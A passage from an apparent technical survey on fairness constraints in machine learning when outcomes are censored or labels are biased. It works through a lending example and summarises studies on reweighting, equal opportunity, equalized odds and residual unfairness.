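Under equal opportunity, the model would wrongly target innocent white Hispanic people almost twice as often as innocent white people, even though the rates were identical in the stop records. Equalized odds narrowed the differences but raised the estimated rate of wrongful targeting for every group. It also fixed the share of armed people the model would miss at 20% in the records, but the estimates for the city were 22% for white people and 12% for white Hispanic people, so both kinds of error favored white people.

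The city figures are estimates, since nobody searched a random sample of New Yorkers. The weights behind them adjust only for precinct and race and are capped at 10, so a combination whose share of the population is 50 times its share of the stops counts only tenfold. Kallus and Zhou also had to assume that, within a precinct and race, residents have the same mix of other features as the people whom officers stopped, including the reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe of residents who never gave an officer a reason to stop them. The exact percentages for the city are therefore much less certain than the study's broader finding, for which it gives good evidence, that a fairness adjustment made on stop records no longer works once the mix of precincts and races changes.

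### What the correction needs

Reweighting requires known group membership, data on the target population, past decisions that depended only on recorded features, and some chance of selection for every kind of person. The running example shows what happens when each is missing.

The developer needs to know each person's group both to compare the groups' true positive rates and to set the weights. Suppose the developer has this information but a policy forbids using it to set the weights. Of the 1,000 applicants with weak files, 750 got loans, so every borrower with a weak file has a weight of 4/3. The best classifier's estimated true positive rate is then 400/533 = 0.75 for group A and 400/467 = 0.86 for group B, although the true rate is 0.8 for both. This false gap of 0.11 is larger than the 0.09 gap estimated with no weights at all.

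**Data on the target population.** A lender has to keep files on the people it refused, and Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that this raises questions of privacy and consumer protection. The files must also cover people who were discouraged from applying. Suppose the lender had discouraged 250 members of group B with weak files from applying instead of refusing them. Its files would show that everyone who applied got a loan, so all the weights would be 1, and the developer would get the uncorrected figure of 0.89 with no sign that it was wrong.

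**Selection on recorded features.** Kozodoi and colleagues describe several ways in which lending decisions can depend on more than the recorded features. Staff may overrule a credit score because of a court judgment that is not among the model's features, or a privacy law may later forbid the lender to use a feature that influenced its old decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) gives interviews and free text as examples of "soft information" that never reaches the data. Kallus and Zhou note that some applicants also choose to take a loan elsewhere, and that whether they can do so is related to their creditworthiness.

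Suppose the lender interviewed group B's applicants with weak files, and its 250 loans to them reached 80 of the 100 who were qualified instead of 50. The developer, who sees only that half of these applicants got loans, still gives each borrower a weight of 2. The weak files then seem to contain 160 qualified people, and the best classifier's estimated true positive rate for B is 400/560 = 0.71. To raise it to 0.8, the developer also accepts 30% of B's weak files. The true rate is then 430/500 = 0.86, against 0.8 for group A, so the correction favors B even though the lender was stricter with B.

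A hiring manager who is prejudiced against a group hires only those members who make an exceptional impression. Those hires perform better than their recorded qualifications would suggest, so a model trained on the people hired overrates the rest of the group. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) calls this effect bias reversal. In the paper's model, the more prejudiced the manager is, the more the algorithm favors the group.

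They tested the idea on stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013. They hid the officers' reasons for each stop from the algorithm, whereas Kallus and Zhou had kept such reasons as features. They then simulated police who were increasingly biased against African Americans, raising the group's share of searches from 80% to 95%. As the bias grew, the algorithm placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the people it scored. The result flipped, and the algorithm inherited the bias, when they trained it to predict the decision to search or counted everyone whom the simulated police had not searched as carrying nothing.

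This is consistent with Kallus and Zhou, whose thresholds can go wrong even when the predictions are correct. Rambachan and Roth impose no fairness constraint and study how predictions change when a decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks. Together, the two results mean that a developer who knows a past decision-maker was prejudiced cannot infer which group the finished classifier will favor.

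**Weighting requires that everyone had some chance of selection.** If the lender had refused every member of group B with a weak file, there would be no such borrowers to weight. The best classifier's true positive rate for B would appear to be 400/400 = 1, with or without weights. Matching it to group A's 0.8 would mean accepting only 80% of B's strong files. B's actual true positive rate would then be 320/500 = 0.64, which is 0.16 below A's.

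This fault is visible in the data, unlike hidden information. Some kinds of applicant have no recorded outcomes, which happens whenever a lender refuses everyone below a cutoff score. Others may have so few that each one gets an enormous weight and the estimate depends on a handful of people. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but leaves part of the censoring uncorrected. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for sample selection often fail for this kind of data even when no information is hidden. They propose using the consistency of experts' decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This would be risky for group B, because a shared prejudice would also make loan officers' decisions consistent.

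### How reweighting does on real loans

To check a correction for missing outcomes, researchers need data from a lender that approved some applicants at random. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data from a company that made small loans in Spain. It had accepted 39,579 applicants in the usual way, rejected 18,047 and approved another 1,967 at random. Of the applicants accepted in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

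The researchers estimated how well a credit model would perform, using only applicants accepted in the usual way, and compared the estimates with its real performance on the random sample. Reweighting did no better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. Its average rank across four measures, where 1 is best, was 2.49, against 2.46 for ignoring them. But it slightly improved the two measures that matter most to a lender, including the expected share of bad loans. Another method, which repeatedly fills in the rejected applicants' outcomes at random using the probabilities from an existing score, had an average rank of 1.06.

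The lender's approvals were fully automated, so hidden information was probably not the main reason for the poor result. The lender had 2,409 features on each applicant, and weights are hard to estimate with that many. The study measured accuracy, not fairness, but a group's true positive rate depends on the same weights, and each group has fewer borrowers to estimate them from.

More elaborate statistical methods may not help if the data lack the necessary information. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reexamines a German bank's data on 9,780 credit applications. The bank accepted 4,000 of them, and 169 of those defaulted. An earlier analysis had tried to correct for the bank's selection, since it declined the applicants it thought most likely to default. The new paper concludes that the data do not identify the selection effect that the earlier method was correcting for.

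### Making different assumptions

A lender that is still making loans can create the missing data. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers a lender that updates its decision rule as new repayments come in. Checking equal opportunity among the people it accepts is useless, because their true positive rate is 1 in every group and the gap is always zero. The lender can instead predict the outcomes of the people it rejects and count those predictions as real. The measured true positive rate in a group is then

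true rate × (1 − rε/φ),

where r is the share of the group that the lender rejects, ε is the average amount by which the predictions overstate how many of the rejected people are qualified, and φ is the share of the whole group that counts as qualified once the predictions are in.

The best classifier in the running example rejects half of group B. If the predictor estimates that 10% of those people are qualified when 20% are, then ε is −0.1 and φ is 0.45. The measured rate is 0.8 × (1 + 0.05/0.45) = 0.89. The lender looks fairer to group B than it is because it underestimates how many of the people it rejects are qualified.

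The paper's algorithm penalizes the measured gap and also penalizes rules that reject people unlike anyone the lender has accepted before. The second penalty pushes the lender to accept some of these people and learn whether they repay. The method still assumes that decisions depend only on recorded features and that everyone has some chance of acceptance, but the lender's partly random decisions now make both true. It also assumes that people with the same features remain equally likely to repay over time.

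In a simulation of lending, the algorithm's average gap in true positive rates was 0.03. Four algorithms that learned only from accepted applicants had gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, and one with access to every applicant's true outcome had a gap of 0.05. The fairer algorithm ended with a lower reward than the four, 1,246 compared with about 1,625, from a starting balance of 1,000. To experiment as freely as the simulated lender did, a real lender would have to give loans to people it expects to default, which can hurt them as well as the lender.

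Sometimes past decisions already contain the randomness. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses bail decisions in New York City, where judges are assigned to cases nearly at random. As with lenient and strict loan officers, the people a lenient judge releases show how those a stricter judge detains might have behaved. Arnold and colleagues report that their algorithms eliminated discrimination and made more accurate predictions. The approach does not require judges to have based their decisions on recorded features, but it does need decision-makers to be assigned almost at random, which does not happen when an automated lender applies a single scoring rule.

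Liu and colleagues assume nothing about why outcomes are missing. They test whether an existing rule is on the frontier between accuracy and fairness, the set of combinations of error rates and disparity where no algorithm can improve one measure without worsening another. For the test, they fill in every missing outcome in the rule's favor, assuming that everyone it rejected would have defaulted. If a better algorithm exists even then, their method produces one that makes fewer errors in both groups, with no more disparity, whatever the missing outcomes really are.

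This works only with error rate as the measure of accuracy and demographic parity as the measure of fairness. It also needs some known repayments and some known defaults for nearly every kind of file, so a lender with a strict cutoff could not use it. For other measures, Liu and colleagues again assume that selection depends on recorded features and that everyone has some chance of being selected. The simplest version also assumes that selection does not depend on group among people with the same recorded features, so it does not cover a lender that treats identical files differently by race. A less restrictive version allows such differences if the weights take group into account. They have not yet published an application to real data.

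Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, makes an intermediate assumption that limits how far the hidden outcomes can differ from the known ones. For people with the same features, the odds of a positive outcome among the hidden cases must be within a factor Γ of the odds among the observed cases. Mansouri uses this limit to bound a model's largest losses, but it can also bound a true positive rate. Of group B's 250 borrowers with weak files, 20% turned out to be qualified. If Γ = 2, between 11% and 33% of the 250 refused applicants were qualified, and the best classifier's true positive rate for B is between 0.75 and 0.84.

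The developer cannot determine from the data which Γ to use. If the lender had chosen its borrowers by interview, as above, the odds would differ by a factor of more than 5, and a limit of 2 would be far too low. Collecting some of the missing outcomes is safer where they exist. Mansouri hid known loan repayments and then recovered about 16% of them, starting with those that would reduce the uncertainty most. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large losses, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

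## Calculating the disparity a constraint leaves when labels are wrong

In the missed positives and lenient labels cases, the data includes everyone, but some labels are wrong. If the errors are unrelated to people's features, a short calculation gives the disparity that remains after a classifier meets a fairness constraint.

### How wrong labels mix the two rates

In the lenient labels case, 625 people in group A are labeled "qualified," of whom 500 are qualified and 125 are not. The best classifier accepts 80% of the qualified people and 20% of the unqualified ones. It accepts 400 + 25 = 425 of the 625, so its recorded true positive rate is 0.68, although its actual rate is 0.8.

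Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove the general rule (Proposition 2). Let s be the share of a group's recorded positives who are truly positive, and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then

recorded TPR = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR.

To derive it, split the group's recorded positives into those who are truly positive and those who are truly negative:

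P(Ŷ = 1 | Ỹ = 1) = s × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Ỹ = 1) + (1 − s) × P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, Ỹ = 1).

This holds for any labels. Next, we assume that among people with the same group and true outcome, the classifier's decision is unrelated to whether the label is wrong. The classifier then accepts unqualified people with a "qualified" label at the same rate as other unqualified people. We can therefore drop Ỹ = 1 from both conditions on the right, which leaves the TPR and the FPR. The running example meets the assumption because the mislabeled people are drawn at random.

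The same argument works for recorded negatives. If v is the share of them who are truly negative, then

recorded FPR = v × FPR + (1 − v) × TPR.

### Missed positives

In the missed positives case, all 300 of group B's recorded positives are qualified, so s = 1. The second term therefore disappears, and the recorded true positive rate equals the actual one. The best classifier accepts 240 of the 300, which gives the correct rate of 0.8.

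Equal opportunity on the recorded labels therefore means equal opportunity on the true labels. Sharma and Deshpande show that this holds for every classifier, however many positives the labelers miss, and even if some of B's qualified and unqualified people are also missing from the data at random. A developer can rely on the test, but the result does not guarantee that training on these labels will find the best classifier among those that pass.

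Equalized odds also compares false positive rates, which the label errors do affect. Group B has 700 recorded negatives, of whom 500 are unqualified and 200 are qualified. The best classifier accepts 100 of the unqualified people and 160 of the qualified ones, so its recorded false positive rate is 260/700 = 0.371 for B, compared with 0.2 for group A. The classifier therefore fails equalized odds even though it treats the groups identically, and it appears to be almost twice as lenient with B's unqualified people.

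Rejecting all 500 of B's unqualified people would not solve this, because the 160 qualified people would still put the recorded false positive rate at 160/700 = 0.23. Judged by the recorded labels, the most accurate way to satisfy equalized odds is to keep the decisions about B unchanged and make worse ones about A. The classifier then accepts 94% of A's strong files (those the best classifier accepts) and 23% of its weak ones. Group A's true positive rate is still 0.8, but its false positive rate rises to 0.371. Both recorded rates are now the same for the two groups, but an unqualified person in A is actually almost twice as likely to get a loan as one in B. The number of wrong decisions about group A rises from 200 to 286.

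### Lenient labels

In the lenient labels case, s is 500/625 = 0.8 for group A and 1 for group B. The best classifier's recorded true positive rates are 0.68 for A and 0.8 for B, so the classifier seems to favor B. A developer can make the recorded rates equal in two ways.

One way to satisfy the constraint is to leave A as it is and lower B's rate to 0.68 by accepting only 85% of B's strong files. B's labels are correct, so its actual true positive rate also falls to 0.68, 0.12 below A's.

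The other is to accept more people from A. This loses less accuracy on the recorded labels, so a developer who wants the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal opportunity will choose it. The classifier accepts all of A's strong files and 37.5% of its weak ones, which gives A a true positive rate of 0.875 and a false positive rate of 0.5. Its recorded true positive rate is then 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8, the same as B's. On the true labels, the gap in true positive rates is 0.075, and the gap in false positive rates, which equal opportunity does not constrain, is 0.3.

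With no constraint at all, a model could have learned the best classifier from these labels. Suppose labelers miss true positives at rate e and mark true negatives as positive at rate f. Among people with the same file,

chance of a positive label = (1 − e − f) × chance of being truly positive + f.

In group A, e = 0 and f = 0.25, so 85% of people with strong files are labeled "qualified," compared with 40% of those with weak files. In group B the figures are 80% and 20%. The constraint makes an otherwise fair classifier unfair. Without it, a model that accepts everyone with a better than even chance of a positive label accepts everyone with a strong file in both groups and nobody else.

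Equalized odds does not reduce the gap in true positive rates. The recorded false positive rates are correct, because all the recorded negatives in both groups are truly negative, but the constraint also equalizes the recorded true positive rates, which are faulty. If A's acceptance rates stay as they are, the constraint requires accepting 84% of B's strong files and 4% of its weak ones, which again leaves a gap of 0.12.

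### A formula for the remaining gap

Rearranging the first relation shows that wrong labels lower a group's recorded true positive rate by (1 − s) × (TPR − FPR). When a classifier has made the recorded rates equal, the true gap is the difference between the two groups' reductions:

residual unfairness = (1 − s_A) × (TPR_A − FPR_A) − (1 − s_B) × (TPR_B − FPR_B).

This has the same form as Kallus and Zhou's result for censored data, where the gap is also the difference between two shifts. In the lenient-labels case, s_B = 1, so only the first term remains. That term is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12 if the developer lowers B's rate, and 0.2 × (0.875 − 0.5) = 0.075 if the developer raises A's.

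The formula also shows that a better classifier can leave a larger gap. If the developer could predict perfectly who in group A is qualified, TPR − FPR would be 1 for that group, but its recorded true positive rate would be 0.8, because a fifth of its recorded positives are unqualified. Matching group B to that rate would leave a true gap of 0.2.

To use the formula, a developer needs s and v. An expert can estimate s by relabeling a random sample of a group's recorded positives, and v by relabeling a sample of its recorded negatives. The two relations then give the actual rate:

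TPR = [v × recorded TPR − (1 − s) × recorded FPR] / (s + v − 1).

For group A under the best classifier, this is (0.68 − 0.2 × 0.2)/0.8 = 0.8. The precision of the estimate depends on the sample size. If the expert relabels 100 of A's recorded positives and finds that 80 are qualified, s has a margin of error of about 0.08. For the developer who lowered B's rate, the estimated gap then ranges from about 0.07 to 0.19.

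### Why equal error rates are not enough

It might seem that labelers who make mistakes equally often in both groups can do no harm to fairness. But s also depends on the base rate b:

s = b(1 − e) / [b(1 − e) + (1 − b)f].

Suppose labelers mislabel 20% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in every group. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, 400 qualified and 100 unqualified people get a positive label, so s, the share of positively labeled people who are qualified, is 0.8. In a group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.2, 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people get a positive label, so s is 0.5. If a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, its recorded true positive rate, measured against these labels, is 0.68 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

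If the developer matches the rates by accepting proportionally fewer people from the first group, that group's true positive rate falls to 0.59, which is 0.21 below the second group's. Although the labelers had no prejudice, the constraint has created a large disparity in favor of the group with fewer qualified members.

Even when s is the same in both groups, a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded labels while its true positive rates differ between groups. If s is below 1, a group can make up for a lower true positive rate with a higher false positive rate. Equalized odds prevents this when s and v are each the same in both groups and the labels are better than random, because matching both recorded rates then requires matching both true rates.

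The table shows when a classifier that meets a constraint on the recorded labels also meets it on the true outcomes, assuming the classifier does better than chance.

| Label errors | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Only missed positives | Holds | Holds only if v is the same in both groups |
| Only true negatives marked positive | Fails in general, even if s is the same in both groups | Holds only if s is the same in both groups |
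| Both kinds, with equal label error rates and equal base rates | Holds only if false positive rates are also equal | Holds |
| Both kinds, with unequal label error rates or base rates | Fails in general | Fails in general |
| Errors that depend on features | Can fail even if s = 1 | Can fail |

Demographic parity is not in the table because it uses no labels, but equal acceptance rates do not guarantee equal true positive rates.

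The last row matters because real errors often depend on features. Suppose labelers again miss 200 of group B's 500 qualified people, but now miss 80% of those with weak files and 30% of those with strong ones. That leaves 280 recorded positives with strong files and 20 with weak ones, all of them qualified, so s is still 1. But the best classifier's recorded true positive rate for B is now 280/300 = 0.93, because the labelers missed most of the qualified people it rejects. If the developer lowers this rate to 0.8 by accepting only 86% of B's strong files, B's actual rate drops to 0.69, and the true gap is 0.11.

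### What biased labels do to a model with no constraint

Missed positives can do more damage without a constraint. In group B, 80% of people with strong files are qualified, but only 48% are labeled "qualified." A model that uses group membership and accepts anyone whose chance of a positive label is above 50% rejects everyone in B. If the model has no group information, its estimate for a strong file is the average of 80% and 48%, or 64%, so it accepts strong files from both groups.

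In the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, missed positives likewise produced the widest gaps where the other features revealed the most about a person's group. When the researchers removed the most revealing features one at a time, label errors widened the gap less, especially in the income data. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) also shows mathematically that a model is more likely to inherit the labels' bias when its inputs reveal group membership.

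Label errors can do harm even when the gap is small. In the employment data, where the features revealed little about group, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell along with the disadvantaged group's. In the running example, if labelers missed every qualified person in B, a model that could not tell the groups apart would estimate a 40% chance of a positive label for strong files and reject everyone. The gap would be zero because no qualified person in either group would get a loan.

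Ceccon and colleagues also removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Removing 80% of them made no statistically significant difference to the gap in any of eight comparisons across seven datasets. Removing all of them significantly widened the gap in two comparisons, by gender in the income data and in the chest X-rays, and narrowed it in one.

They then relabeled a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positives and compared training with the group against training without it. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons. Most of these differences were well within the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence for leaving the group out. The clearest difference was a reduction of 0.13 in the income data, where marital status defined the groups. Still, the results suggest that collecting more data on a disadvantaged group may not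 help if its labels are biased.

### Constraints in a lending simulation

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports simulations by Baumann and colleagues that apply fairness constraints to biased labels and measure the results on true outcomes. In one, a bank's clerks are more lenient with men about repayment deadlines, so men look more creditworthy than equally creditworthy women.

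Each run had 100,000 simulated people, about half of them women. A hidden score determined whether a person was creditworthy. This score depended on factors such as salary and on chance, but not on gender. To produce the recorded labels, the researchers subtracted the same amount from every woman's score, added some noise and applied a cutoff. They trained a model on these labels and used the same labels to set separate thresholds for men and women. With unbiased labels, the model was 86% accurate and had a true positive rate of 0.82 and a false positive rate of 0.11 for both genders.

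As the researchers subtracted more from women's scores, the model became less accurate. Thresholds chosen to satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds on the recorded labels failed to do so on the true outcomes.

Equal opportunity fails here because the label errors are not random, as they were in the missed positives case. Subtracting a fixed amount from women's scores mainly affects those just above the cutoff, so the women who keep a positive label have unusually high scores. A threshold that most of them pass is too strict for creditworthy women in general. The same problem arose in the example where labelers mostly overlooked weak files.

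Demographic parity and hiding gender from the model did work. Neither method uses the labels to compare men with women, but each succeeded because of how the researchers built the simulation.

Demographic parity worked because men and women were equally creditworthy and the bias lowered every woman's score by the same amount. This left the women's ranking unchanged, so accepting the same share of women as of men selected the right women. Baumann calls this success an "artefact" of the uniform shift. In a further simulation, the clerks were harsher toward women with below-median salaries and more lenient toward women with higher ones, which changed the women's ranking. Demographic parity still equalized acceptance rates but had little effect on the other disparities.

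It also depends on the groups being equally qualified. In a simulation of college admissions, past discrimination had given one group lower skills, and test scores measured those skills correctly. As the difference in skills grew, demographic parity made the model less accurate and widened the gap in true positive rates.

Hiding gender worked under both kinds of clerk because no other feature in the lending simulation was related to gender. A real lender can rarely assume this. In the income data that Ceccon and colleagues used, a model given the other features of a random man and a random woman could correctly identify the man 93% of the time.

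### The same amount of noise, aimed at one group

In all these examples, the constraint fails because the labels are wrong. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows that equalized odds can also cause large losses when the developer knows the true error rates but the evidence about one group is noisier.

Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each is qualified. A lender sees one signal per applicant, "qualified" or "unqualified," and does not see the applicant's group. In the first situation, the signal is wrong with probability ε for everyone. In the second, it is always right for group A and wrong with probability 2ε for group B. Averaged over all applicants, a lender that follows the signal makes the wrong decision with probability ε in both situations.

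In the first situation, following the signal also satisfies equalized odds. In the second, suppose the lender accepts people with a "qualified" signal with probability p₁ and people with an "unqualified" signal with probability p₀. Its false positive rate is p₀ for A and (1 − 2ε)p₀ + 2εp₁ for B. These rates differ by 2ε(p₁ − p₀), so for any nonzero ε, however small, they are equal only if p₁ = p₀. The lender then has to ignore the signal, and half its decisions are wrong.

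The noise is in the evidence the lender decides from, not in the training labels, so the result does not measure the residual unfairness that wrong labels cause. It also depends on requiring exact equality and on hiding the group from the lender. A lender that knew each applicant's group could follow the signal for B and reverse a share 2ε of its decisions for A. It would then satisfy equalized odds with an error rate of 2ε. If ε is 0.1, 20% of its decisions would be wrong instead of 50%, and all the additional errors, compared with following the signal for both groups, would fall on group A.

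## When the constraint alone is enough

In the missed positives case, the equal opportunity test is still right even though the labels are wrong. Blum and Stangl prove the stronger result that, if the label errors are random and the two groups are equally qualified, training on the wrong labels under an equal opportunity constraint can produce exactly the classifier that the right labels would have produced. The developer doesn't need to know how many labels are wrong.

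Like the running example, their model has equal base rates, a best classifier with the same error rate η in both groups, and accurate data for group A. In group B, some qualified people are randomly missing from the data, and labelers have randomly marked others as unqualified. The fullest version of the model also removes some of B's unqualified people at random. The best rule for B may differ from the best rule for A, so the developer can't simply learn a rule from A's accurate data and apply it to B.

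### How equal opportunity restores the best classifier

Without a constraint, a model trained on the missed-positives labels rejects everyone in B, because only 48% of B's strong files are labeled "qualified".

| Classifier | Recorded errors in A | Recorded errors in B | Total recorded errors | Total true errors | Equal opportunity on recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts strong files in A only | 200 | 300 | 500 | 700 | No |
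| Accepts strong files in both groups | 200 | 320 | 520 | 400 | Yes |
| Accepts nobody | 500 | 300 | 800 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Accepts everyone | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,000 | Yes |

Under equal opportunity, a classifier that rejects all of B makes many recorded errors in A. Its true positive rate is 0 in B, so it must also be 0 in A, where 80% of people with strong files are correctly labeled "qualified." Rejecting only some of the strong files also increases recorded errors. For example, rejecting a tenth of them in each group removes 2 errors in B and adds 30 in A. The best classifier therefore has the fewest recorded errors of any that satisfies the constraint.

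Blum and Stangl first prove that the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. They then prove that, of the other classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on that data, only the one that accepts nobody and the one that accepts everyone could rival it.

### How much bias the constraint can absorb

Comparing the best classifier with each rival gives two inequalities. Let r be group B's share of the population and e the rate at which labelers miss its qualified people. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of B's qualified and unqualified people who remain in the data. The constraint recovers the best classifier if

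(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2e)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2e)β₊] > 0.

Sharma and Deshpande prove that in this model the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. In the running example r = 0.5, η = 0.2, e = 0.4 and nobody is missing, so the left-hand sides are 0.28 and 0.68. These match the table, where accepting nobody adds 280 recorded errors on the 1,000 strong files and accepting everyone adds 680 on the 1,000 weak ones.

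With the other numbers unchanged, the constraint works as long as labelers miss fewer than 75% of B's qualified people. Without it, training goes wrong once they miss more than 37.5%. If B were a third of the population or less, the constraint would work at any error rate below 100%. But if B is half the population and labelers miss 80% of its qualified people, the constraint fails badly, and the most accurate classifier that satisfies it on the recorded labels accepts nobody in either group.

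Sharma and Deshpande also study bias that builds up over time. If labelers missed 40% of B's remaining recorded positives in each round, they would have missed 64% in total after two rounds and 78% after three, so the constraint would stop working in the third round.

The constraint is enough in the example because every file is either strong or weak. Suppose files came in every grade and both groups had the same mix. Equal opportunity would then lead to one cutoff for everyone. Among people whose chance of being qualified is q, a share q of those in A and 0.6q of those in B carry a "qualified" label, so accepting them reduces recorded errors only if q + 0.6q > 1. The cutoff would therefore be 62.5% instead of 50%. The classifier would treat the groups equally but wrongly reject people in both whose chance of being qualified is between 50% and 62.5%.

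Sharma and Deshpande extend the theorem to less tidy data in three ways:

- The best classifier's error rate can vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a limit under one half and the base rates remain equal. The inequalities, with this limit in place of η, are then sufficient.
- The data can take any form if the classifier may decline to decide uncertain cases. Suppose it declines whenever a person's chance of being qualified is between 20% and 80%, and satisfies equal opportunity on the rest. Under the same inequalities, with 0.2 in place of η, constrained training on the biased data makes the same decisions about everyone outside that range.
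- Any data and any type of model will do if the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity and remains the most accurate after small distortions of people's chances of being qualified. When nobody is missing, the size of distortion it can withstand must be at least r × e, or 0.2 in the running example.

### Why the other remedies recover less

Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting. The developer gives extra weight to members of B labeled "qualified" until their share of B's total weight matches the qualified share of A's. The model is then trained without a constraint. In the missed positives case, each of B's 300 recorded positives gets a weight of 7/3. "Qualified" labels then outweigh "unqualified" ones by 560 to 260 among B's strong files, while "unqualified" labels outweigh "qualified" ones by 440 to 140 among its weak files, so the model makes the right decision on both.

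Reweighting can fail when two kinds of bias cancel out in the totals. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, a quarter of each group is qualified, and qualified people can be identified perfectly from their files. In a group B of 1,000 people, labelers overlook 125 of the 250 who are qualified, and 500 of the 750 who are unqualified are missing from the data. The data then show 125 qualified people out of 500, which is a quarter, just as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of B's qualified people are labeled "unqualified", and if labelers overlooked slightly more than half, the model would reject everyone in B. The equal opportunity constraint still recovers the best classifier.

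An equalized odds constraint works when people are missing from the training data at random, but not when labelers mislabel people. If labelers mark some positives as negatives, for example, the best classifier violates the constraint.

Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. Label errors don't change how many people a classifier accepts, so in the missed positives case the best classifier still accepts half of each group and satisfies the constraint. Blum and Stangl call demographic parity inadequate for label errors too, but their counterexample involves missing people. Sharma and Deshpande derive separate inequalities for demographic parity, which also come to 0.28 and 0.68 in the running example.

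In that counterexample, half of each group is qualified, the files again show exactly who is qualified, and half of B's qualified people are missing. The best classifier accepts half of A but only a third of B's remaining members. If the groups were originally the same size, accepting a quarter of B's unqualified people would equalize the rates with the fewest errors. Sharma and Deshpande's inequalities for demographic parity hold here even though the best classifier violates the constraint, so a developer should not rely on them when people are missing.

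Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, reach the same conclusion about demographic parity for a wider range of data. When base rates are equal, a constraint on acceptance rates can undo random label errors. But when people are missing from the data, even the correct model may show a disparity on the remaining data, and forcing that disparity to zero moves the classifier away from it.

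### What happens with real amounts of data

The theorems assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated the model with limited data. A fifth of their simulated people belonged to group B, and the best classifier misclassified 40% of people, twice the rate in the running example. They deleted some qualified members of group B from the training data, trained a simple seven-parameter classifier under equalized odds, and counted how often it agreed with the best classifier.

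Average agreement was 84% with 300 training examples, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 300 examples and 90% of B's qualified people deleted, agreement within B was about 64%. Even with 3,000 examples, a model trained without the constraint came closer to the best classifier than one trained with it when 20% or fewer of B's qualified people were deleted. If the dataset is small and the bias is mild, a developer whose goal is accuracy may do better without the constraint.

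Unequal base rates were a bigger problem than a shortage of data. When the best classifier accepted 80% of A and 50% of B, agreement within B was 42%, even with 30,000 examples. Akpinar and colleagues also report that the constraint failed when the labels were noisier in one group. But they used equalized odds, which Blum and Stangl had already shown cannot recover from label errors, so the failure is not evidence against equal opportunity.

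Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested a wider range of methods on four standard datasets and a synthetic one. They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data in 100 different combinations, separately relabeled up to 90% of the group's positives, and scored the models on unaltered data. Many fairness methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew. A simple form of reweighting, Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach, and Jiang and Nachum's method (described below) remained stable. Logistic regression with no fairness constraint was also reasonably stable and often fairer than the methods designed for fairness. When scoring models on the four real datasets, the researchers treated the original labels as true, though some may be biased too.

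### Working out the weights from the constraint

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* also assumes that the true labels satisfy the constraint, but uses this assumption to calculate a weight for each training example. Jiang and Nachum suppose that labelers try to be accurate but have a certain amount of bias. The recorded labels are then as close to the true ones as that bias allows, where closeness means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

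If the constraint is demographic parity, this assumption means that prejudice multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. With a factor of 1/4, a person whose true chance of being qualified is 99% still has a 96% chance of a "qualified" label, but a person whose true chance is 50% has only a 20% chance. Labelers therefore err mostly in doubtful cases. The bias of Jung's loan officers, which showed mainly in weaker applications, fits this pattern better than it fits random error.

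To undo the bias, the developer has to multiply the odds back. The algorithm finds the right factor by trial and error:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Compare each group's acceptance rate with the overall rate.
3. Raise a coefficient λ for any group whose rate is too low and reduce it for any group whose rate is too high.
4. Give the group's recorded positives a weight of exp(λ)/(1 + exp(λ)) and its recorded negatives a weight of 1/(1 + exp(λ)), which multiplies the odds by exp(λ).
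5. Retrain and repeat.

Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right coefficients, training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a somewhat different mix of people. The method doesn't change the labels, which they consider legally safer because changing them might count as training on falsified data. It can also enforce equal opportunity and equalized odds, but these constraints depend on the true labels, so the algorithm approximates the constraints using the recorded labels.

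Random errors like those in the running example don't fit the assumption. Correcting the odds takes a factor of 4.3 for B's strong files and 1.8 for its weak ones. But any factor between 1.09 and 7.3 puts the strong files above 50% and the weak ones below it, so the algorithm can still find the best classifier. Its estimates of each person's chance of being qualified will be inaccurate, which matters to a lender that also uses them to set interest rates.

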